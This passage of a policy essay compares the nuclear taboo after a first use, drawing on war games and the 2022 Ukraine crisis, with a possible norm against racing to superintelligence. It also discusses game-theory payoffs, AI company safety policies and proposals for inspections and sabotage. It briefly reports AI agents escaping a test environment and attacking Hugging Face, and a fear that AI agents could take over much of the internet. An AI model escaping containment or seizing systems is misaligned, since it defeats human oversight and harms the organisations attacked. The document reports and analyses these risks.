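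According to The Star's *US must avoid ‘uncontrollable escalation’ into nuclear war with China and Russia* (2024), the report argues for more regional nuclear weapons so that the United States could prepare a "proportionate nuclear response" to limited use. It also warns that America's allies might lose confidence in its protection. The organisers of the 2019 workshop recommended nearly the opposite. They wanted better conventional options so that a president would not have to choose between a nuclear reply and a weak one.

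The 2019 workshop considered how to save the taboo after one small state had broken it, while the CSIS experts had to consider two great powers that could both strike again. A proportionate nuclear reply might persuade those powers to stop, which would save many lives. But three states would then have used nuclear weapons within a short time, which would be hard to call an aberration. Because the CSIS scenario starts with two attackers, we also can't use it to judge whether one breach would have led to another.

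Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025) wrote *Global Nuclear Effects*, a review of research on the economic damage from nuclear use, for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They warn that even one nuclear weapon could set off disruptions that spread through markets, supply chains and digital networks around the world.

This economic damage could discourage imitation, because an attacker that depended on trade would suffer even if nobody punished it. Fitzpatrick's requirement that nuclear use be seen to fail might then be easier to meet. But bystanders would suffer too, and a government facing a financial crisis might be reluctant to make it worse by imposing sanctions. The damage would also do least to restrain a country like North Korea, which has little foreign trade.

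## War games and the 2022 Ukraine crisis: what decision-makers do at the threshold

The experts at the 2019 workshop predicted what a president would do after a North Korean strike. In a war game, players make such decisions themselves, as leaders or commanders. Another team plays the enemy, and umpires work out the results. Nobody dies, so players may take risks that they would avoid in office. But the games can feel real to people who have also been through a crisis. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Schelling's games, said during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are".

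### Why American officials held back

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines declassified records of American war games to find out why players decided against nuclear attacks. According to a review by Ludvik (2019), the study covers 26 games between 1958 and 1972, with senior political and military leaders among the players. Players discussed enemy retaliation in twelve games, the weapons' lack of military usefulness in nine, and reputation in eight. Ethics came up in only three games, and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

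Of the players' reasons for not using nuclear weapons, a strike by another country would most weaken the worry about setting a precedent, which they hardly mentioned. The enemy would still be able to retaliate, and in five of the games that was the only reason they gave. This supports the hopeful version of the tradition account, in which most of the reasons for restraint remain after the first use. However, a strike that succeeded in deterring an enemy might remove the players' doubts about whether nuclear weapons are useful. In a game called DETEX, the American team could not see how using small nuclear weapons would deter further attacks, even though the designers had tried to make the weapons look attractive and safe.

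Ludvik takes the rarity of moral arguments as evidence that few policymakers shared a taboo, but people do not always state their moral reasons. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, says that many of the people there had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War and did not take nuclear war lightly. A player who found a strike abhorrent might still have told the generals in the room that it was impractical.

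Ludvik also finds roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable, which is a further reason for caution about the counts. In addition, the published description of one scenario is just "Poland crisis", which makes it hard to tell whether restraint was surprising. Ludvik is more confident that the officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. That difference is another reason not to treat public surveys as a guide to what leaders would do.

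### What players do after a first use

Proud Prophet, a secret American exercise in 1983, is the best-known game about what follows a first use. Schelling provided the idea. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the aim was to test existing war plans, especially for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis. The strategist Paul Bracken, who took part, described the result in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American side used limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet side to stop, but the Soviet side replied with a massive attack, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

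One game cannot show that limited strikes always fail, especially when Americans are guessing how Soviet leaders would behave. The game may also have made control look easier than it would be. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) points out that communications and damage assessment would be much worse in a real war.

During the Obama administration, two groups of officials considered the same Russian nuclear strike and chose different responses. The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* relays journalist Fred Kaplan's account. In the scenario, Russia invades a Baltic country, NATO drives the invaders back, and Russia fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO troops or at a base in Germany. In one group, military officials wanted to reply with nuclear weapons. A civilian official argued that NATO was already winning with conventional forces and could rally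 the world against the first nuclear use since 1945. After hours of discussion, most of the group agreed with him.

A month later, members of the Cabinet discussed the game, and a majority quickly chose to fire low-yield nuclear weapons at Belarus. Their reason, according to a Slate article quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, was "to maintain credibility among our allies and adversaries". Belarus had taken no part in the Russian attack and had no nuclear weapons of its own. Presumably it seemed a safer target than Russia, which could destroy American cities. But many governments would have seen the strike as a new nuclear attack on a non-nuclear country rather than as punishment of the first user.

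Kaplan's first group chose a conventional reply, as the 2019 workshop's participants mostly expected, but the more powerful officials chose a nuclear one. Both groups faced the same scenario, so the difference must have come from who was in the room and how they argued. This makes it hard to defend a confident prediction of how a president would respond.

### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

Most later games reveal little about reactions to a first use. Matthew Cancian's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) says that they have mostly either ended when somebody used a nuclear weapon or scripted the nuclear use. A recent example is a game at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described in CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026). In its scenario, Russia uses nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, and North Korea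 carries out a demonstration explosion in a separate crisis. The second use was scripted, as in the CSIS scenario.

Cancian and his colleagues let the players decide. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) describes 15 games, with 85 participants in all, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. In seven of them, a Chinese team facing defeat used nuclear weapons, typically between 12 and 30. The American teams responded in four ways:

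| American response | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the war | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Nuclear attack on China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Nuclear attack on Chinese cities, or on targets inside them | 3 | Global nuclear war |
| Limited nuclear attack on Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | Taiwan returned to its position before the invasion |

Five of the seven American teams replied with nuclear weapons. Some teams first tried to ignore the Chinese strike and continue with conventional forces, but this led to more nuclear strikes, and they then had to choose between a nuclear reply and withdrawal. These results are a serious problem for Doyle's proposal to answer a first use without nuclear weapons, at least against an attacker with a large arsenal.

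The limited American reply worked in the only game where a team tried it. The American team used eight warheads to neutralise the Chinese troops on Taiwan, and both sides then accepted peace. One success is not enough to recommend the method, and Cancian thinks both countries would have been better off settling before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

In two other games, China opened the war by detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. One American team responded in the same way and the other did not respond, but in both games the war continued with conventional weapons until the invasion began to fail. A first use that kills few people can apparently stay isolated for a while. That would spare lives, but it might also make nuclear weapons seem easier to control.

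We can't read the number of nuclear wars in these games as a forecast, because the players were military commanders and the designers deliberately minimised politics. Some players still worried that breaking the taboo would damage their country's reputation. *Politically Unthinkable* asks why nuclear use happens in nuclear scenarios generally but not in practice, and argues that designers should include the political difficulties of crossing the threshold. If those difficulties usually stop leaders, a game that leaves them out will produce too many nuclear strikes.

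Results also vary between designers. In an exercise run by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the Chinese team fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam because the United States had attacked the Chinese mainland. In Cancian's games, conventional attacks on the mainland never led to a nuclear response. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that campaigns for a stronger nuclear arsenal, concluded from its own Taiwan exercise that a nuclear war could stay below a large-scale strategic exchange but might be long and indecisive. Three of Cancian's 15 games ended in a large-scale strategic exchange.

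Language models have played similar games, but those games are weaker evidence about governments. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead invented nuclear powers through 21 crises, and 95 percent of the games included tactical nuclear use. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, falling to 18 percent at the threshold of tactical use. The models were trying to win a game with artificial rules, sometimes by a deadline, and had no cities or voters to lose. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions. War on the Rocks, a national security website, argues that such games provide data about language models.

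None of these games continues past the end of the war. They can therefore help show whether a first use would lead to escalation but, like the surveys, not whether it would make nuclear use acceptable in later wars.

### The autumn of 2022

Russia's war in Ukraine is the nearest real case. By September 2022, Russian troops were retreating quickly in the north-east. On 21 September, President Putin called up reservists and said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. Nine days later, he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and cited the United States' use of nuclear weapons against Japan as a precedent, although no state had used them in the 77 years since.

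Cancian writes that Russia seemed on the verge of using nuclear weapons in October 2022. David Sanger of the *New York Times* later reported that the CIA had put the chance of nuclear use at 50 percent or higher if Ukrainian troops broke through in the south and looked likely to retake Crimea. The newspaper had also reported that Russian military leaders discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, though Putin did not take part. American officials said they saw no sign that Russia was preparing to use one.

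The US government publicly threatened "catastrophic consequences" without saying what they would be. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said American officials had been more specific in private. According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, that after a nuclear strike the United States would reconsider every limit it had placed on its actions in Ukraine. He also warned that Russia would be isolated to a degree Russians could not fully appreciate. David Petraeus, a retired general, guessed that NATO would destroy Russia's forces in Ukraine and its Black Sea fleet with conventional weapons, but he was not speaking for the government.

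China and India had not joined the Western sanctions and were buying large amounts of Russian oil, so their disapproval could harm Russia more than further Western criticism. On 26 October, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. On 4 November, during a visit by the German chancellor, President Xi Jinping said that the world should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Neither man publicly accused Russia of making such threats. Later that month, the G20 countries, which include Russia, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

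### Warnings or a lack of need

American officials have suggested that the warnings worked. Antony Blinken, Biden's secretary of state, told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that he had reason to believe China had told Russia not to use nuclear weapons. It is plausible that the warnings worked, because they were about escalation and isolation, the two consequences that matter most in the tradition account, and some came from countries whose support Russia needed.

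The dates support this view only weakly. On 27 October, Putin said a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. Xi's public statement came eight days later, so it cannot have caused Putin's, though a private Chinese message might have. Singh had spoken to Shoigu only the day before Putin spoke. Washington's private warnings had begun in September, early enough to have influenced him.

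Putin's own explanation may be true. Ukrainian troops were spread over a long front, so one small nuclear weapon would have destroyed few of them, and using many would have contaminated land that Russia had just claimed. Russia also avoided the disaster that most worried the CIA. In November it withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson in good order, and Ukraine did not reach Crimea. In Cancian's games, Chinese teams used nuclear weapons when they thought defeat might bring down their government. Losing Kherson humiliated Putin but did not threaten his rule in that way.

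The lack of military need probably did more to restrain Moscow than the warnings did. But the two explanations are compatible, because a small penalty is enough to deter a leader who expects to gain little from a nuclear strike. The warnings may have been enough in October 2022, but they might have failed if the Russian army had collapsed. Putin may also never have come close to ordering a strike. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American research organisation, complained that reporters, academics and officials often listed the reasons for nuclear escalation but left out the reasons for restraint.

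The crisis therefore shows which penalties governments were willing to threaten, but not which they would have imposed. India and China gave up little by objecting to nuclear use in general. After a real strike, they would have had to decide whether to stop buying Russian oil.

### Threats and doctrine since 2022

Russia continued to make nuclear threats. In March 2023, Putin announced he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. In November 2024, he signed a new doctrine that, as Cancian notes, broadened the situations in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The previous version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack if it threatened the state's existence, while the new one requires only a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both,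 a provision that plainly fits Ukraine and its Western allies.

Russia's behaviour has been more restrained than its doctrine. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region from August 2024 until the following spring, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that Russia could have used to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either with a nuclear strike. But its threats raised fears of escalation that made Washington slower to give Ukraine long-range missiles. Other governments could learn that nuclear threats are useful even if using nuclear weapons is not.

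Leaders could also learn that nuclear threats lose their effect over time. Despite Russia's threats, Washington eventually supplied Ukraine with long-range missiles and let it fire them into Russia. In May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other for four days with missiles and drones, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi said afterwards that India would not tolerate nuclear blackmail. If leaders come to assume that their opponents are bluffing, they may cross a limit that an opponent really would defend with nuclear weapons.

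Nuclear weapons are under fewer formal limits now than in 2022. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. That October, Trump said of Iran, "We don't have to", giving much the same reason for restraint as Putin had four years earlier. Neither man ruled out using nuclear weapons if he decided he had to.

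## Racing to superintelligence: how a norm would fare after one open violation

Putin and Trump were explaining why they had kept to a restraint more than 75 years old. No government has promised not to race to superintelligence, so nobody has a record of restraint to break. But people in the AI industry already compare the technology with nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, likened the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

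Both comparisons are about building a dangerous technology. Neither man asked whether a norm against racing would survive a violation, as restraint in using nuclear weapons might survive a nuclear strike. Any answer is an inference from the nuclear debate, models, and cases in which other restraints were broken.

### What restraint exists in late 2026

The broadest call for a norm is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. By June 2026 the institute listed about 134,000 signatures. The signatories include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign behind the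 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The signatories don't all describe their request in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures and says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The institute also published a US poll in which 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This conclusion goes too far, because someone can want regulation and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

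A second call came from inside the companies in July 2026, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". By the following day, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now.

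Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. He added that pacing does not mean halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

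OpenAI soon matched the pledge on evaluators, but the two governments that matter most were less receptive. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirements. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make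 sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". These controls concern how a company supervises its models, so a company could follow all of them and still race.

In September, the United States and China also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

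Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state report that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control". These are agreements about using AI and handling accidents, and neither government has offered to build it more slowly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among their unresolved disputes.

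None of this is a norm with a record of being kept. The closest to a kept promise is the pledge to admit evaluators, which is only a few months old. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with them, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not providing the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Even full access would only help outsiders detect a race, and it would not forbid one.

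Some of the belief that could support a norm against racing already exists. Leaders were talking of a nuclear taboo before there was a long record of non-use, so a norm can begin as talk. But openly pursuing superintelligence carries little stigma so far. In 2025 Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, presumably to attract people.

### What companies have said they would do if a rival defected

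No norm against racing to superintelligence exists, so the closest evidence of how a violation would affect restraint is in AI companies' safety policies. These policies concern safeguards more than speed, but they cover the case in which one developer holds back and another does not.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements", but it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards would have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

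OpenAI said in advance that a single violation by a rival could lead it to loosen its own safeguards, though it promised only to consider doing so, and not to go as far as the rival. The conditions would prevent a complete collapse, but they would become easier to meet as the rival behaved worse. If the rival's model already let anyone plan a cyberattack, a second model with weak safeguards would add little to the danger, so OpenAI could cut its own safeguards a long way and still be more careful than the rival. If every company had this clause, the least careful company's safeguards would determine how far the others could cut theirs.

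Anthropic's change is more troubling because no particular violation prompted it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was never absolute, since a 2024 version let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

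So the expectation that others would not hold back was enough to weaken a promise. This resembles Paul's warning that the nuclear tradition can decline without a breach. In November Amodei made a different promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He didn't say whether it would still stop if a rival disagreed and carried on, which is what matters here.

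Some evidence suggests, however, that a company can accept some delay while its rivals are free to continue, at least after an embarrassing accident of its own. According to Axios, Altman said that the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's own AI agents had carried out the attack after escaping a test environment.

Companies also copy each other's restraint, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick pledge on evaluators fits his account. In the threshold model, this is a cascade in the other direction, where each company that holds back makes it easier for the next to do so. But a company can let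 evaluators in without falling behind in the race, so the example doesn't show that rivals would copy a delay that would set them back.

### A game in which the violator can win outright

A country that built superintelligence first might never have to face its rival again, whereas a violator in the repeated game always does. If its systems could disable other countries' weapons or outpace their economies, nobody could punish it.

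We can add this possibility to the game and keep the same payoffs: 3 each for mutual restraint, 5 for a lone violator, 0 for its victim and 1 each for mutual violation. Suppose that a lone violator wins outright with probability q and then earns 5 in every later round. Otherwise the race continues, and both sides earn 1 for ever. After the first round, the violator therefore earns an average of 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, per round. Restraint is at least as good when:

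3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + 4q)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ(1 − q), so the discount factor δ must be at least 1/(2(1 − q)). If q, the chance of winning outright, is zero, this minimum is 1/2, as in the basic game. It rises to 2/3 when q is 1/4 and to 1 when q is 1/2, so at that point restraint fails for any government that discounts the future at all.

The chance of an outright win also makes suspicion more dangerous. Suppose that a government with a discount factor of 0.9 thinks its rival may violate in this round. If the government holds back and the rival violates, it gets 0 now and risks getting 0 for ever. If both violate, assume that neither wins and each earns 1 per round. We can then work out how likely the rival's violation can look before holding back stops being worthwhile:

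| Chance that a lone violator wins outright | Minimum discount factor for restraint | Highest tolerable chance that the rival violates (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 94% |
| 1/4 | 0.67 | 68% |
| 2/5 | 0.83 | 26% |
| 1/2 | Out of reach | None |

In the first row, a government can be almost sure that its rival is about to cheat and still do better by waiting. In the third row, it does better by racing once it thinks the chance that its rival is about to cheat is above about one in four. A rumour about a secret project might then be enough to make a government start racing, even if it is neither greedy nor reckless.

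The more forgiving rule from the basic game does even worse. Under that rule, a violator that fails to win gets 0 for one round, and then both sides return to restraint. If the chance of winning outright is above 4 percent, this penalty deters nobody, however patient, because the prize lasts forever and the penalty lasts only one round. If superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, mild punishment after a failed attempt could not protect the norm.

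In the game so far, the winner controls what it has built. If a winner instead has an 80 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and losing control is worth 0 in every later round, the prize averages 0.2 × 5 = 1 per round. That is the same as an endless race, so the chance of winning no longer matters and the minimum discount factor falls back to 1/2. If the violator expects to lose control at once, it doesn't collect the 5 in the first round either. Violating then earns 0 and restraint earns 3, so there is no temptation to violate, even without a threat of punishment.

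A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have no more reason to build one first than second. This is a hopeful difference from nuclear weapons, since a government that drops a nuclear bomb can be confident that the bomb will not act against it.

But governments and companies disagree about the danger. Suppose two governments each have a discount factor of 0.6 and one chance in four of winning outright. One puts the risk of losing control at 80 percent and holds back. The other puts it at 10 percent, so it values the prize at 4.5 per round. Restraint would require a discount factor of 0.64, which is above its 0.6, so it races. The most optimistic party therefore determines whether there is a race, and the parties best placed to win may also be the most optimistic, since they have chosen to build the technology. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but thezvi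 replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why Anthropic would notice in time if it were false.

### Why one violation might be enough

Much of the hope that nuclear non-use would survive a breach rests on its long history. A norm against racing that was adopted in 2027 and broken in 2029 would have almost no history, so people would have little reason to treat the violation as an aberration and might well decide that the norm had never been real. Similarly, the powers that promised in 1939 not to bomb cities soon abandoned those promises.

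The norm would also lack a shared image of horror. Photographs of Hiroshima and its survivors helped people see what nuclear use meant. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-known AI accident of 2026, but Amodei concedes that it is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. Such a disaster might create the missing image, but the first accident bad enough to frighten everybody might also be one that nobody could stop.

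Racing to superintelligence would not necessarily acquire the same image as using a nuclear weapon. A nuclear strike kills people by itself, whereas a company that races might harm nobody for years, or might release a medicine that saves many lives. Foreign governments would have to condemn the company for harm it might cause later.

The norm's limit is unclear. The institute behind the Statement on Superintelligence defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Outsiders can't observe whether a system has passed that point, and experts might disagree even if they could test it. Racing is even harder to define because it depends partly on motive. Amodei insists in an essay that his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but thezvi concludes from the same essay that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence. If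 well-informed people disagree about whether a company is racing when it explains itself at length, hostile governments are unlikely to agree about a military laboratory.

The US government has made the term "superintelligence" more confusing by applying it to existing AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an order of 29 September telling agencies to adopt the term wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence". Under a norm against racing, that might have sounded like admitting a violation, but he was boasting about an industry that already exists. A norm that forbade "superintelligence" in this sense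 would forbid chatbots.

After a violation, governments and companies could exploit the norm's vagueness. In Sauer's terms, they would be contesting the norm. The violator could argue that its system was only a research tool, that it was moving at a safe pace, or that its rival had started first. Each excuse would be harder to disprove than a claim that a nuclear explosion had been an earthquake.

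Fear of falling behind would then push others to follow, as it did with nuclear testing in 1961, and the stakes in an AI race are far higher. Even people who want to slow down make their support depend on what rivals do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants tight limits on China's access to chips. China's leaders can reasonably see such limits as a plan to keep China behind, which gives them less reason to uphold a norm that America wrote.

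Bystanders would find it expensive to punish a violator. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the stock market's value is now tied to expectations about AI. If the American government shut down a leading company for racing, it might damage millions of people's savings. Investors would know this and might bet that the government would back down.

### Whether others could stop a race in time

A race, however, takes time, whereas a nuclear strike is over within minutes and other states can only respond afterwards. A country that openly began racing to superintelligence would still need to build data centres, train models and test them, which might take months or years. Other countries could try to stop it before anyone knew whether it would succeed. If they stopped it, nobody would have died in the breach, so there might be less demand for revenge than after a nuclear attack.

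In the game, restraint is out of reach if a violator would have a one-in-two chance of winning outright. If other countries could stop half of all such attempts before they succeeded, that chance would fall to one in four, and restraint would again be possible for governments with a discount factor of at least 2/3. If they could stop four in five, a discount factor of about 0.56 would be enough. Threatening to punish the violator afterwards does not lower its chance of winning. Two proposals from 2025 rely on stopping such attempts before they succeed, one through inspections and the other through sabotage.

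The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations and have inspectors monitor runs above a hundredth of that size. Countries would register their specialised AI chips and move all but the smallest clusters into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build. If a country broke the rules or refused to join and continued on a dangerous path, the members could respond with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and eventually with force.

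This would give the norm something closer to a bright line. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing a facility has done, but they cannot see whether a model is superintelligent. Inspections would also help governments clear up false suspicions, which matters because a rumour could be enough to start a race.

However, even a clearly written limit would be hard to maintain and verify. Better methods let developers get the same capability from less computing, so a limit that was safe one year might be too high the next. Lowering it would mean inspecting ever smaller clusters, which are easier to hide. A ban on research would be even harder to verify, because researchers can keep their ideas in a notebook. A ban on very small nuclear tests is similarly hard to verify.

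The draft treaty would also require companies to give up training that they now do routinely, because they passed its limit several years ago. The record of nuclear non-use began with a pause after a war, and nobody had to close a profitable industry to continue it. The institute concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases restraint on the threat of sabotage rather than on an agreement. The paper describes a condition called mutual assured AI malfunction, modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, go on to bomb data centres.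 Knowing this, no state would expect such a bid to succeed. The paper treats this as roughly the situation great powers are already in, and recommends making it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

This proposal requires rivals to be able to detect a dangerous project and attack it, but not to trust each other or believe that racing is wrong. That is plausible for the largest data centres, because they use as much electricity as a city and cannot easily be moved. The proposal could make inspections more attractive, since a country that let inspectors in would be less likely to have its data centres attacked by mistake.

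The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on what would trigger an attack. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. A state trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence would have to strike before the rival finished, on the basis of chip purchases, power use and intercepted messages. Waiting for certainty might leave it too late to act, particularly if AI systems were already speeding up the work of improving themselves, but striking early might destroy an ordinary data centre belonging to a nuclear power and start a war needlessly. Stating clearly what would provoke an attack might help, but a rival would then know how far it could safely go.

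Sabotage might not work for long either. Engineers can rebuild a data centre, and destroying one does not erase copies of a model stored elsewhere. A state can also move its work underground, as Iran did at Pickaxe Mountain. Data centres would be harder to bury because they need so much power and cooling, but a government that thought its survival depended on one might pay for it. The threat of sabotage, though meant to discourage a race, could also make the next attempt more secret and so harder to stop.

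Even successful sabotage would restore restraint only through fear, and Doyle would not have called a nuclear taboo restored if only fear upheld it. For AI, the reason for restraint might matter less at first, since people who fear extinction would presumably accept a halt for any reason. It would matter later, because a country that held back only out of fear of sabotage would start again as soon as it could protect its laboratories. Governments might also come to see attacks on one another's data centres as normal, and an attacker with its own AI programme would find it hard to prove that it wanted to stop the race rather than win it.

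The two proposals are stronger together. Inspectors could give a country evidence it would otherwise lack when deciding whether to sabotage another's project, and the possibility of sabotage would give countries a reason to let inspectors in. The new US–China channel for incidents could help slightly by letting one side explain an accident before the other mistook it for a violation. It would not reveal a secret project, because each government chooses what to report.

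It would also matter a lot whether a company or a government broke the norm. A government can seize a company's computers, cut off its electricity or arrest its managers, as China jailed the scientist who edited embryos. A single company's violation might therefore be easier to reverse than anything in the nuclear record, if its own government wanted to reverse it. At the Shenzhen summit, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump said the technology's "bad elements" needed careful management. He also said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it.
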